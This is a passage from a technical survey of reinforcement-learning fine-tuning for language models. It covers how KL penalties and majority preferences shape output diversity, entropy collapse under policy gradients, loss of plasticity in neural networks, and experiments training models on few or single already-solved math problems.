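The paper's title fits the case of equal rewards less well. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If the reference model gives one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the optimal policy keeps that ratio, so it isn't multimodal by their definition. But the imbalance was there before training, and the penalized objective doesn't make it worse.

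When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is favored. In one example from the paper, the rarer of two answers has a reward of 1.0 and the more common one has a reward of 0.75. The rarer answer is favored when β is below about 0.13, and the more common one when it is above. Both get substantial probability only when β is near that value. GX-Chen and colleagues propose evening out the target distribution by raising the reward of rare good answers just enough to offset their lower reference probability. They also show that reversing the KL divergence, which researchers sometimes recommend for preserving variety, still leaves equally rewarded answers with the same relative probabilities as in the reference distribution.

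### Majority preferences

Preference tuning rarely produces exact ties, so the exponential matters more there. The usual reward model assumes that if a share *p* of raters prefers one output to another, the two rewards differ by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Putting this difference into the formula for the odds gives

π\*(1)/π\*(2) = (π_ref(1)/π_ref(2)) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this two-outcome proposition in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, both for RLHF and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one of two equally common outputs, their odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the model's odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million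 to one.

Maximizing reward amplifies weak preferences in the same way. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would use the majority technique 58 times as often as the other. If only the minority technique works on a problem, most repeated attempts will make the same mistake.

The KL penalty combines an entropy term, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across outputs, with a term that rewards outputs that are likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues weight the two terms separately. With a weight of 1 on the entropy term, the policy's odds match the raters' 4 to 1, adjusted for the reference model. In practice, the researchers got the best results with a smaller weight, between this setting and standard training. One possible reason is that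 raters make mistakes. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the comparisons used for training, and much of that disagreement is thought to be noise. Sharpening toward the majority is useful if the disagreement is error but harmful if it reflects real differences in taste or opinion, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

### When training misses the optimum

For pass-or-fail rewards, the penalized optimum looks harmless. Its odds of success are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β), so at β = 0.1 a model that starts with a 10% success rate should reach about 99.96%. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its correct answers unchanged.

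A real network may be unable to represent this distribution. Dymetman built a case small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. The outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first symbol directly. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six correct sequences, which together got at most about 3% from the policy at either value of β.

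Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the limited policy, since concentrating on one correct sequence is easier than reproducing the right proportions. This explains the loss of six of the nine correct sequences, because no policy of this kind can cover more than three and always be correct, but it doesn't explain the loss of 111 and 222. A policy that kept all three remaining sequences in their reference proportions would also have always been correct, with a smaller KL penalty. Gradient ascent must have failed to find this better solution. In a second test, Dymetman let the last symbol depend on both earlier ones, so that the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, but training still collapsed when β was small.

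A likely explanation is that early leads grow during training. While many answers are still wrong, the reward changes the policy quickly and favors the common answers. The penalty later corrects the imbalance, but at a rate proportional to β. Suppose a policy has only two answers, both correct and equally common in the reference model, and training has brought their odds to 99 to 1. Exact gradient flow needs about 1,650 time units to bring the odds back to 2 to 1 at β = 0.01, and ten times as long at β = 0.001. The optimum preserves the reference odds, but a training run that ends before reaching it may not.

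### How an update changes entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, adapt an earlier result into a rule for the direction in which entropy moves. Suppose an update changes the logit of each action *a* by a small amount δ(*a*). The softmax function then changes the action's probability by π(*a*)(δ(*a*) − δ̄), where δ̄ is the average of δ under the policy. Entropy is H = −Σ π(*a*) ln π(*a*). Inserting the changed probabilities and keeping only first-order terms gives

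ΔH ≈ −Σ π(*a*)(δ(*a*) − δ̄) ln π(*a*) = −Cov(ln π(*a*), δ(*a*)).

The covariance is positive when the logits that rise most belong to actions that are already likely. The logit change δ(*a*) is the learning rate times π(*a*) times the advantage for the plain policy gradient, and the learning rate times the advantage for the natural policy gradient. Entropy therefore falls when likely actions tend to have high advantages, and rises when rare actions do.

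Suppose a policy chooses between a correct answer with reward 1 and an incorrect one with reward 0, and gives the correct answer with probability *p*. If *p* starts at 0.1, entropy rises until *p* reaches 0.5, because training moves probability to the less common answer, and then falls. Under the plain gradient, entropy falls about 40 times as fast at *p* = 0.9 as at *p* = 0.99. A model's outputs can therefore become more varied while it learns an unfamiliar answer, and most of the later narrowing happens before reward is saturated.

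Cui and colleagues checked the rule on a language model with 7 billion parameters. During training, the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive, with higher values on easier prompts. But two curves can both trend downward without matching at each step, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the two quantities under several training settings. The paper suggests this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while practical training uses other optimizers. The rule explains why entropy falls more reliably than it predicts how much entropy will fall at the next step.

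The derivation also assumes a tabular policy. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and introduces Entrocraft, a method that steers entropy by discarding some rollouts. Its theorem compares the log-probability of a sampled token with a baseline, which is the average log-probability of the other tokens, weighted by how much probability each loses in the update. If the sampled token is above the baseline, a positive advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. In simpler terms, entropy falls when probability moves from unlikely tokens to a likely one.

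The theorem holds for any network if the steps are small, but the baseline depends on the update, so one can't know it in advance. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the baseline during training and found that the sampled answers were on average well above it. They also explain why GRPO loses entropy even though the advantages in each group average to zero. The model gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, so the entropy lost by reinforcing correct answers outweighed the entropy gained by discouraging wrong ones.

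Discouraging a wrong answer can lower entropy as well as raise it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four cases. Entropy usually falls when an update encourages a likely token or discourages an unlikely one, and usually rises when it encourages an unlikely token or discourages a likely one. This matters near saturation, where a lone failure gets a large negative advantage. If that failure was an unlikely answer, discouraging it narrows the policy further.

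Chen and colleagues also cite a result that the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy, so the gradient vanishes as entropy approaches zero.

### What zero advantages imply

If every advantage is exactly zero, the reward changes no logits, the covariance is zero and entropy does not change. A saturated prompt therefore cannot narrow the policy through its own reward. The narrowing must have happened earlier, while some rollouts of that prompt still failed, or come from training on other prompts with mixed results, which updates the same parameters. Cui and colleagues discarded every prompt whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong, and entropy still fell to near zero, so the prompts with mixed results were enough to cause the fall.

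This conclusion depends on exact ties. Suppose a reward model gives four rollouts 0.901 and four 0.900. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four rollouts had succeeded and four had failed. With graded scores, training can therefore keep narrowing the policy because of differences that no reader would notice. Rewards based on agreement among the model's own answers are another exception, because answers that differ can't all match the majority.

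A learned critic can also produce nonzero advantages when all the rewards are equal. If it predicts 0.9 and every rollout earns 1, the update slightly raises the probability of each sampled answer. These effects cancel out on average over all the answers the policy might have given, but a single batch contains only some of those answers, and the policy can drift toward them.

The KL penalty and an entropy bonus can change entropy even when the advantage is zero, as on a prompt that the model always solves. Optimizers with momentum, such as Adam, can too, because they keep moving the parameters for some steps after the gradient reaches zero.

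Clipping causes a different problem because it changes the updates on prompts with mixed results. Trainers often reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates, and clipping makes them ignore a token once its probability has moved too far. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), limiting decreases in a token's probability raises entropy, and limiting increases lowers it. The covariance rule leaves out clipping, so it can mispredict entropy in these runs.

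## Laboratory experiments on networks that stop being able to learn

The saturated policy in the reward swap relearned slowly only because its gradient was small, whereas a network that has lost plasticity learns slowly even when the trainer gives it the correct output for every input.

### Comparison with a fresh network

The usual test is to train an already trained network and a freshly initialized one on the same new target, with the same data and number of training steps, and then compare their errors. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) defines loss of plasticity by this comparison.

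Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, turn the comparison into a formula. Let L(θ) be the average error that remains after a fixed amount of training on randomly chosen targets, starting from parameters θ. Plasticity is then

P(θ) = b − L(θ),

where b is the error of a trivial prediction. The change over a training run, P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), equals L(θ₀) − L(θₜ), so b cancels. A negative value means that the network now learns new targets less well than it did at the start.

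The target is the sine of 100,000 times a random network's output, so even similar inputs get unrelated values. Adding the trained network's current average prediction to the target keeps that network from starting at a disadvantage merely because its outputs have drifted away from zero. Each network trains for 2,000 steps, which is enough for a fresh one to solve the task. The test uses no reward, so neither low entropy nor uninformative groups can explain a poor result. The result still depends partly on the choice of target, because a network could do badly on random targets and well on a task related to its earlier training.

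### Capacity loss in agents that see almost no reward

Much of the early evidence comes from agents that play Atari games. These agents use a network to predict the total future reward of each action, called its value, and mostly choose the action with the highest prediction. The training target is the reward just received plus the network's own discounted prediction for the next state. The target therefore changes as the network learns, even if the game stays the same.

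Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, first tested moving targets outside reinforcement learning. Using 1,000 images of handwritten digits, they trained networks to match the outputs of 30 random networks, one after another. With a fixed amount of training, small networks ended later targets with larger errors. Networks with about a million parameters benefited from the earlier targets and ended later ones with smaller errors. They then saved copies of three kinds of Atari agent during training and trained each copy to fit random targets. In most games, later copies fit the targets modestly worse on average.

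The damage was worse where reward was rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent must complete a long sequence of moves before it scores, nearly every prediction target is zero. The researchers recorded the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer, for 5,000 game states. They put these in a matrix and counted the singular values above a small threshold. This count, the feature rank, measures roughly how many independent ways the network has of telling states apart. It fell in games where reward was rare, and in some agents the features collapsed almost completely. Training agents to predict random signals as an extra task raised the rank and improved their scores in Montezuma's Revenge.

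Agents with low feature rank also tended to play poorly. In games where Rainbow, a strong agent, fell short of human performance, most runs with low feature rank scored less than half the human average. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one run made progress only after its features had recovered. These are correlations, but the researchers also tested an intervention, InFeR, which adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to keep reproducing their initial values, scaled up by a factor of 100. It greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, even for a simpler agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions, so poor exploration wasn't the only obstacle in that game.

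InFeR slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced the slowdown and sometimes eliminated it, which suggests that InFeR was using up capacity the agent needed.

### Bad data or a damaged network

An agent that plays badly also collects bad data, so a low score alone doesn't show that its network has changed. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of bad data from those of a changed network in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "primacy bias" to mean overfitting to early experience in a way that harms later learning.

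In the first experiment, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and trained on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. It still hadn't recovered after collecting almost a million new data points. This treatment is far harsher than normal practice, and the agent's own bad data could have kept it from recovering.

In the second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step of experience learned poorly. The researchers then gave its replay buffer, the record of all its experience, to a fresh agent with the same settings. That agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. This removes the ambiguity, because it shows that the data was good enough and the old network couldn't learn from it.

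In the doctoral thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) suggests that early training might be harmful because an agent's first prediction targets have so little structure that its network learns to memorize them.

### Inactive units and long task sequences

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the damage in individual units. They called a unit dormant if its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, fell below a threshold. The share of dormant units rose steadily as Atari agents trained, and faster when the agents made more updates per step of experience. Dormant units tended to stay dormant, and removing them didn't affect the agent's score.

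Changing training targets seem to be the main cause of dormancy. On an image-labeling task, dormancy fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. It also rose in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, where the data didn't change but the value targets did. Dormancy fell when the researchers replaced those targets with fixed random ones. They also trained two networks to copy a strong agent, one with many dormant units and one freshly initialized. The fresh network kept improving, while the other got worse.

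The most extensive study is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to learn to tell two kinds of object apart. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, so a drop in accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

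In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognize 100 classes of images, with five added at a time. This task does get harder, so the researchers compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to hurt, and at 100 classes the old network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's.

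Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that developers also use for preference tuning. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, its feature diversity had dropped and its weights had grown. Keeping the task the same doesn't prevent this collapse, because the policy keeps changing the data it learns from. They acknowledge that experiments of this kind can't fully separate the ability to learn from the ability to collect useful data.

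### Four proposed mechanisms

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, its gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can't adjust the weights leading into it. These "dead" units leave the network with fewer working parts. But in their 2023 experiments, Lyle and colleagues often found loss of plasticity in networks without dead units.

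**Growing weights.** Normalization layers rescale the signals passing through a network, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant *c* leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by *c*. An ordinary gradient step then changes the weights by 1/*c*² as much relative to their size, or one ninth as much if the weights have tripled. Penalizing large weights preserved plasticity in the ImageNet sequence for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty helped less in the walking task because it made the weights too small for the policy to produce good behavior consistently.

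**Falling feature rank.** If two states have the same features, no change to the final layer can give them different predictions. The earlier layers have to separate them first, which takes longer. High rank alone isn't enough for learning, since an agent also needs useful data and a stable update rule.

**Sharp curvature.** Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Along a direction with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ. Training is stable only if η is below 2/λ for the direction with the highest curvature. If that direction has curvature 1,000 and another has curvature 1, halving the error in the second direction takes almost 700 steps at a safe step size of 0.001. Lyle and colleagues compared a trained network with one whose parameters took random steps of the same size. Training increased curvature more and made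 the gradients of different examples conflict more often. Gradient descent, rather than just any movement away from a well-chosen starting point, therefore caused the sharpening.

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) propose a different account in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*. In their experiments, networks lost plasticity as the number of directions with curvature fell. The two accounts are compatible, because a network could have a few very steep directions and many flat ones.

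Lyle and colleagues tested the first three mechanisms (weight size, feature rank and the number of dead units) across several tasks and found that none of them alone could explain the loss of learning ability in general. They consider curvature crucial but hard to reduce to one number. The mechanisms may also reinforce each other, so a remedy for one can work without showing which came first.

### Language models

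Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents individual tokens. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a new copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other eight languages.

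At first, more training in other languages made most models better at learning Vietnamese. The largest model's score, the area under its error curve, improved by more than 1.5%. Eventually the trend reversed in every model, and it reversed later in larger ones. The researchers fitted this formula to the turning points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning gets worse. Doubling a model's size delays the turning point by about 77%. The formula predicts a turning point after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the sizes in the experiment.

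Three of the smaller models also got worse at learning Vietnamese when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so switching languages wasn't the only cause. With the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The researchers reset the optimizer at the start of each block, so outdated optimizer settings are an unlikely cause.

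Internal measurements again gave no single explanation for the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

The study doesn't involve reward, and its effects are small. Its baseline is each model's own score after one cycle rather than a fresh network's score, so a model past its turning point may still learn Vietnamese faster than a fresh one would. The study provides good evidence of decline, but it doesn't show that training from scratch would be better.

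In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate math solutions, for either 2 or 32 passes over the data, and then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to both versions. After 32 passes, the error on the training data was almost zero and entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. The model trained for 32 passes started slightly ahead, with an average score of 10.0 over eight tests, against 9.1 for the other. Reinforcement learning then raised its score by only 4.9 points, to 14.9, while the other model gained 7.9 points and reached 17.0.

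Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to lost plasticity. The longer-trained model had larger gradients during reinforcement learning, yet its parameters moved less. Its gradients may have kept changing direction, which makes an optimizer such as Adam take small net steps. But low entropy could also explain the smaller gain. A model that gives nearly the same answer eight times produces more uninformative groups, even if its network has lost no plasticity. The difference in reward gains fits both explanations. Training both versions on new worked solutions would separate them.

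### Abrupt and gradual change

Experiments on plasticity usually switch abruptly from one task to another, which is rare outside the laboratory. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, made the same changes in small steps. When the labels of images changed, they gradually moved from the old labels to complete uncertainty, and then to the new labels. For tasks whose old and new examples could not be matched, they trained on a mixture of both and slowly shifted the proportions. Networks kept their plasticity longer under gradual change on all four benchmarks, two with images and two with text.

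Their explanation is that a sudden change can leave the parameters in a poor local minimum of the new task, while a gradual change lets them follow a good minimum as it moves. The proof assumes that each small change only slightly stretches or rotates the error surface, so the new task has a minimum exactly as good as the old one. Real tasks needn't be related in this way. Gradual change also can't be a complete remedy, because the ant robot and the language models trained on a constant mixture lost plasticity even though their tasks never changed.

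### Restoring plasticity

The simplest remedy is to reset part or all of the network to random weights and let it relearn from stored data. Nikishin and colleagues did this at regular intervals. The average score of one agent on 26 Atari games rose from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where human performance is 1. Two agents that control simulated robots improved from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Erasing the stored data at each reset was very harmful, so the method depends on keeping it.

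A freshly reset network performs badly until it has relearned, which could be dangerous in a physical robot. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by keeping two networks. One acts while the other learns from the shared data. At fixed intervals, the acting network is reset and the two swap roles. Over four robot-control tasks and two training settings, this improved the average score during training by about 12% compared with ordinary resets.

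Sokar and colleagues gave dormant units new incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so that the change barely affected the network's output. This let agents make many more updates per step of experience without collapsing. Dohare and colleagues continually reset a tiny share of the least-used units. This eliminated the loss of the ability to learn in the image task with 100 classes and, combined with a slight penalty on large weights, largely prevented it in the walking task.

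**Rebalancing the weights.** Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, keep more of what the network has learned. They replace each weight matrix W with the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length one:

W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2).

This sets every singular value to 1. A matrix that amplified one pattern tenfold and shrank another to a tenth would now pass both on at equal strength. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, that weights closer to this form give tighter limits on curvature, better guarantees on feature rank and more even activity across units. The calculation adds less than 1% to training time. FIRE did better than ordinary training and standard resets on image tasks, a small language model and reinforcement learning. The network could still train on its old data in all of these tests, so they don't show how much it would remember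 without that data.

*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) adjusts each unit's threshold during training to keep its firing rate, meaning how often its input is positive, in a target range. A unit that never fires is dead, and one that always fires is of limited use because it only passes on a linear combination of its inputs. Measures of dormancy miss these always-on units. In the ImageNet sequence, Sokar and colleagues' method nearly eliminated dead units but left many others firing on 75% to 95% of inputs. Adjusting the thresholds matched or beat the reset methods on both of Dohare and colleagues' image benchmarks, without erasing any weights.

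Liu and colleagues averaged their over-trained language model with the model from before imitation training, then restored the original weights of the units that contributed most to its overconfidence. The average score dropped to 5.4, but reinforcement learning raised it to 17.5, slightly above the 17.0 of the model trained by imitation for only 2 passes. This procedure also makes the outputs more varied, so the result doesn't show whether the over-trained network had become less able to learn or was sampling too narrow a range of outputs to learn from.

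Experiments on normalization have produced conflicting results. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues got some of their largest improvements from layer normalization, while Dohare and colleagues found that normalization worsened the loss of the ability to learn. In Robine and colleagues' tests, batch normalization worked well with a penalty on large weights. A remedy's effect seems to depend on what else is in the network.

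### Could constant high reward have the same effect?

An agent that always earns zero has a constant prediction target, and its features can collapse. An agent that always earns the maximum may also have a nearly constant target, so a similar collapse is plausible. None of these experiments shows this, because none held an agent's reward at a constant high level and then measured how well its network learned something new.

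The 2022 paper by Lyle and colleagues includes a theorem that makes the analogy more precise. It describes a simplified learner with a freely adjustable feature vector for each state and infinitely many outputs with fixed random weights. Under one choice of scale, the features approach

Φ = (I − γP)⁻¹ R εᵀ,

where P contains the probabilities of moving between states, γ is the discount on future reward, R lists the expected reward in each state and ε is a random vector. If every reward is zero, all features go to zero, as the paper points out. Suppose instead that every state earns the same reward *c*. Each row of P adds up to one, so every state ends up with the same feature vector, *c*/(1 − γ) times ε. At *c* = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100ε. The features are large, but the final layer still can't tell any two states apart.

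This second result follows from the theorem but has no experimental support. Under the theorem's other choice of scale, the features vanish whatever the reward is, so the effect isn't unique to constant reward. A real network can also predict a constant more easily by adjusting its output bias and leaving its features mostly unchanged.

Values can still differ between states when reward is high. If an agent always reaches a goal worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the value is 1 at the goal but only 0.37 a hundred steps earlier, so the network still has to distinguish states. Values become constant when a language model always succeeds and its trainer doesn't discount future reward, because every token then has a value of 1. This affects only methods with a critic. GRPO doesn't predict values, and when all the rewards in a group are equal, they produce no reward gradient that could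 damage the network.

Some experiments bear indirectly on the question. In one of the 2022 digit tasks, every image is first labeled 0, and later labels mark a growing set of digits. Small networks got worse at fitting the later targets, but the experiment had no matching sequence without the constant start, so the effect of that start is unknown. Sokar and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it caused the decline, since dormancy fell under fixed targets, though those targets varied from one input to the next.

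The tested mechanism most closely linked to saturation involves the optimizer. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained a network with Adam to memorize random labels perfectly and then changed the labels. Training diverged and most of the ReLUs died. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a slower running average of its square. Both averages are tiny after perfect memorization, and when the labels change, the numerator grows faster than the denominator, which makes the steps too large. With Adam's usual settings and a sudden, steady gradient, the steps peak at about 6.6 times their normal size after a dozen updates. Using a larger constant in the denominator and a faster-updating average of the squared gradient prevented the failure. A critic that had learned to predict constant success could take similarly oversized steps when the task changed, whereas a saturated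 policy's gradient would stay small at first.

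## Training experiments on problems the model already solves

Researchers have trained language models on so few problems, or such easy ones, that nearly every rollout soon succeeds. This comes closer to holding reward at its maximum than the plasticity experiments did.

### Eight problems

Rahman and colleagues give saturation an exact date. Their saturation step is the first training step *t* at which the average reward *r̄*(*t*) reaches 99% of its highest value in the whole run:

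*t*_sat = min { *t* : *r̄*(*t*) ≥ 0.99 × max *r̄* }.

The search leaves out the last 50 steps. The threshold is relative, so a run whose reward peaks at 0.7 counts as saturated at about 0.69. Even if the reward peaks at 1, one rollout in a hundred can still fail at the saturation step, so some signal can remain.

The researchers trained models with GRPO on eight math problems. They first removed problems that the model solved in all or none of 16 attempts, then drew the eight at random from several levels of difficulty. They repeated each problem eight times per batch. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH.

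| Model | Saturation step | Gain before saturation | Best further gain afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

The last column uses the best later score, which makes an improvement more likely to appear, so values this small are good evidence that useful learning had nearly stopped. The shortage of problems doesn't explain the size of the early gains. When each eight-problem run saturated, a run with 2,048 problems scored about a point lower, on average, on two math tests.

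Learning sometimes continued after saturation. On graph puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model saturated after only 29 steps. By then, its accuracy on one held-out type of puzzle had risen 10.1 points, and it later rose up to 7.1 points more.

Rahman and colleagues argue that models that saturate quickly are memorizing answers. They had another language model check whether the reasoning in each correct solution supported its final answer. On math, the Llama model's reasoning supported its answers much less often than the Qwen models' did. Llama's solutions were also more varied than Qwen's, so low diversity can't explain its poor results. But most of that variety came from solutions whose reasoning didn't support the answer, and among the well-supported solutions, Llama's were no more varied than Qwen's.

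In the other two domains, supported reasoning alone didn't distinguish the models. Nearly all correct science answers had supported reasoning, and on graph puzzles Llama scored about as well as Qwen. Only diversity among well-supported solutions identified the best learner in all three domains. This combined measure comes from the same few models whose results it explains, so it needs to be tested on others.

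The researchers also tried to lengthen the productive phase. They trained the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate solutions to 43,500 math problems, using full reasoning traces for one version and only the final solutions for another. With full traces, reward rose for longer before saturating, and more of the reasoning supported the answers. Reinforcement learning on eight problems then improved the test scores of this version, but not of the one trained on final solutions. Training the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the imitation step made the gains from reasoning traces much larger, but the version that had seen only final solutions still didn't improve.

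This is better evidence than a comparison of Llama with Qwen because the starting model and the problems are the same. It shows that what a model learns before reinforcement learning affects how long reward remains useful. It doesn't show that supported reasoning is the cause, since the model also learned to write much longer solutions from the traces, which contained nearly four times as many tokens.

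### One problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained models on a single problem. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 attempts. With the best choice of problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Its average over six math tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% when trained on the larger set.

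One of the problems that worked well was to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got everything right except the last step, the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The answer key has 12.8. In 128 attempts, the model gave 12.7 about 58% of the time and the rewarded answer only 6% of the time. Training therefore had to teach the model a slightly wrong number. Correcting the key made little difference to the test scores.

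Training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising. The researchers call this post-saturation generalization. The average score across six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when the model trained on the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on a geometry problem. By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the sail problem mixed a correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, but its MATH-500 solutions were still readable and 74% were correct.

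If every rollout succeeds, GRPO's advantages are all zero and provide no learning signal. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued learning to the entropy bonus in their training objective, which keeps pushing the policy to vary its outputs, so the policy occasionally gets the solved problem wrong. At 99.5% accuracy, for example, about five of 1,024 attempts fail, and each failure gets a large negative advantage.

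Two observations support this account. The part of the gradient that comes from reward stayed above zero after step 100, and test scores improved little after step 150 without the entropy bonus. Adding the bonus raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes rollouts more random, added another 0.8. Weight decay and the KL penalty had almost no effect. The delayed improvement therefore differs from "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training data and much later starts to generalize, usually with the help of weight decay.

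Occasional failures explain where the gradient comes from, but not why it helps with other problems. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the solved problem keeps exploration in check, because the bonus encourages new ways of writing solutions while the reward discourages those that lead to a wrong answer. They didn't test this.

The bonus is also hard to control. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that, with few training problems, a simple entropy bonus often raises entropy so far that the model writes incoherent text. The gibberish about the sail may be a mild case of this. When Wang and colleagues trained with the bonus and no reward, MATH-500 accuracy rose to 63.4% within 20 steps and later fell to zero.

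### How much of the gain is formatting

A model could gain 27 points without any reward because, before training, it often failed to present an answer. Up to 40% of its MATH-500 responses trailed off into repetition, and only 60% put a final answer in the box that the grading program reads. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding any readable final answer, right or wrong. This raised MATH-500 accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% from rewarding the correct answer to the sail problem in the matching comparison. Learning to present an answer could account for about 80% of the gain from rewarding the correct answer on MATH-500, and about two-thirds of that gain on the six-test average.

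*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* interprets short training runs similarly. Its grader accepts a response if any boxed answer is correct, and this more lenient rule raised the untrained model's score on every test.

Better formatting doesn't explain the improvement after saturation. Between steps 60 and 1,860, the share of MATH-500 responses with a boxed answer fell from 97.4% to 94.2%, while accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.0%. Accuracy rose by nearly as much when a language model graded the responses by looking for the correct answer anywhere in the text. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so this gain is probably real but modest.

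The Qwen models may also have been unusually easy to improve because their pretraining data overlapped with the test problems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that one-example training and even random rewards produce large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but smaller ones for Llama and OLMo models, and attributes the difference to this overlap. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on the sail problem raised a Llama model's average only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and almost every Llama run was getting worse before step 200.

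*Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the one-example experiment with logic puzzles. Training on one puzzle improved accuracy on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. The paper concludes that training on one example mostly draws out abilities the model already has. This fits the math results, where training on a single algebra problem also helped with geometry and number theory. Those subjects share an answer format and were all in the model's earlier training, so drawing out an existing ability could help with all of them.

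### Reconciling the two results

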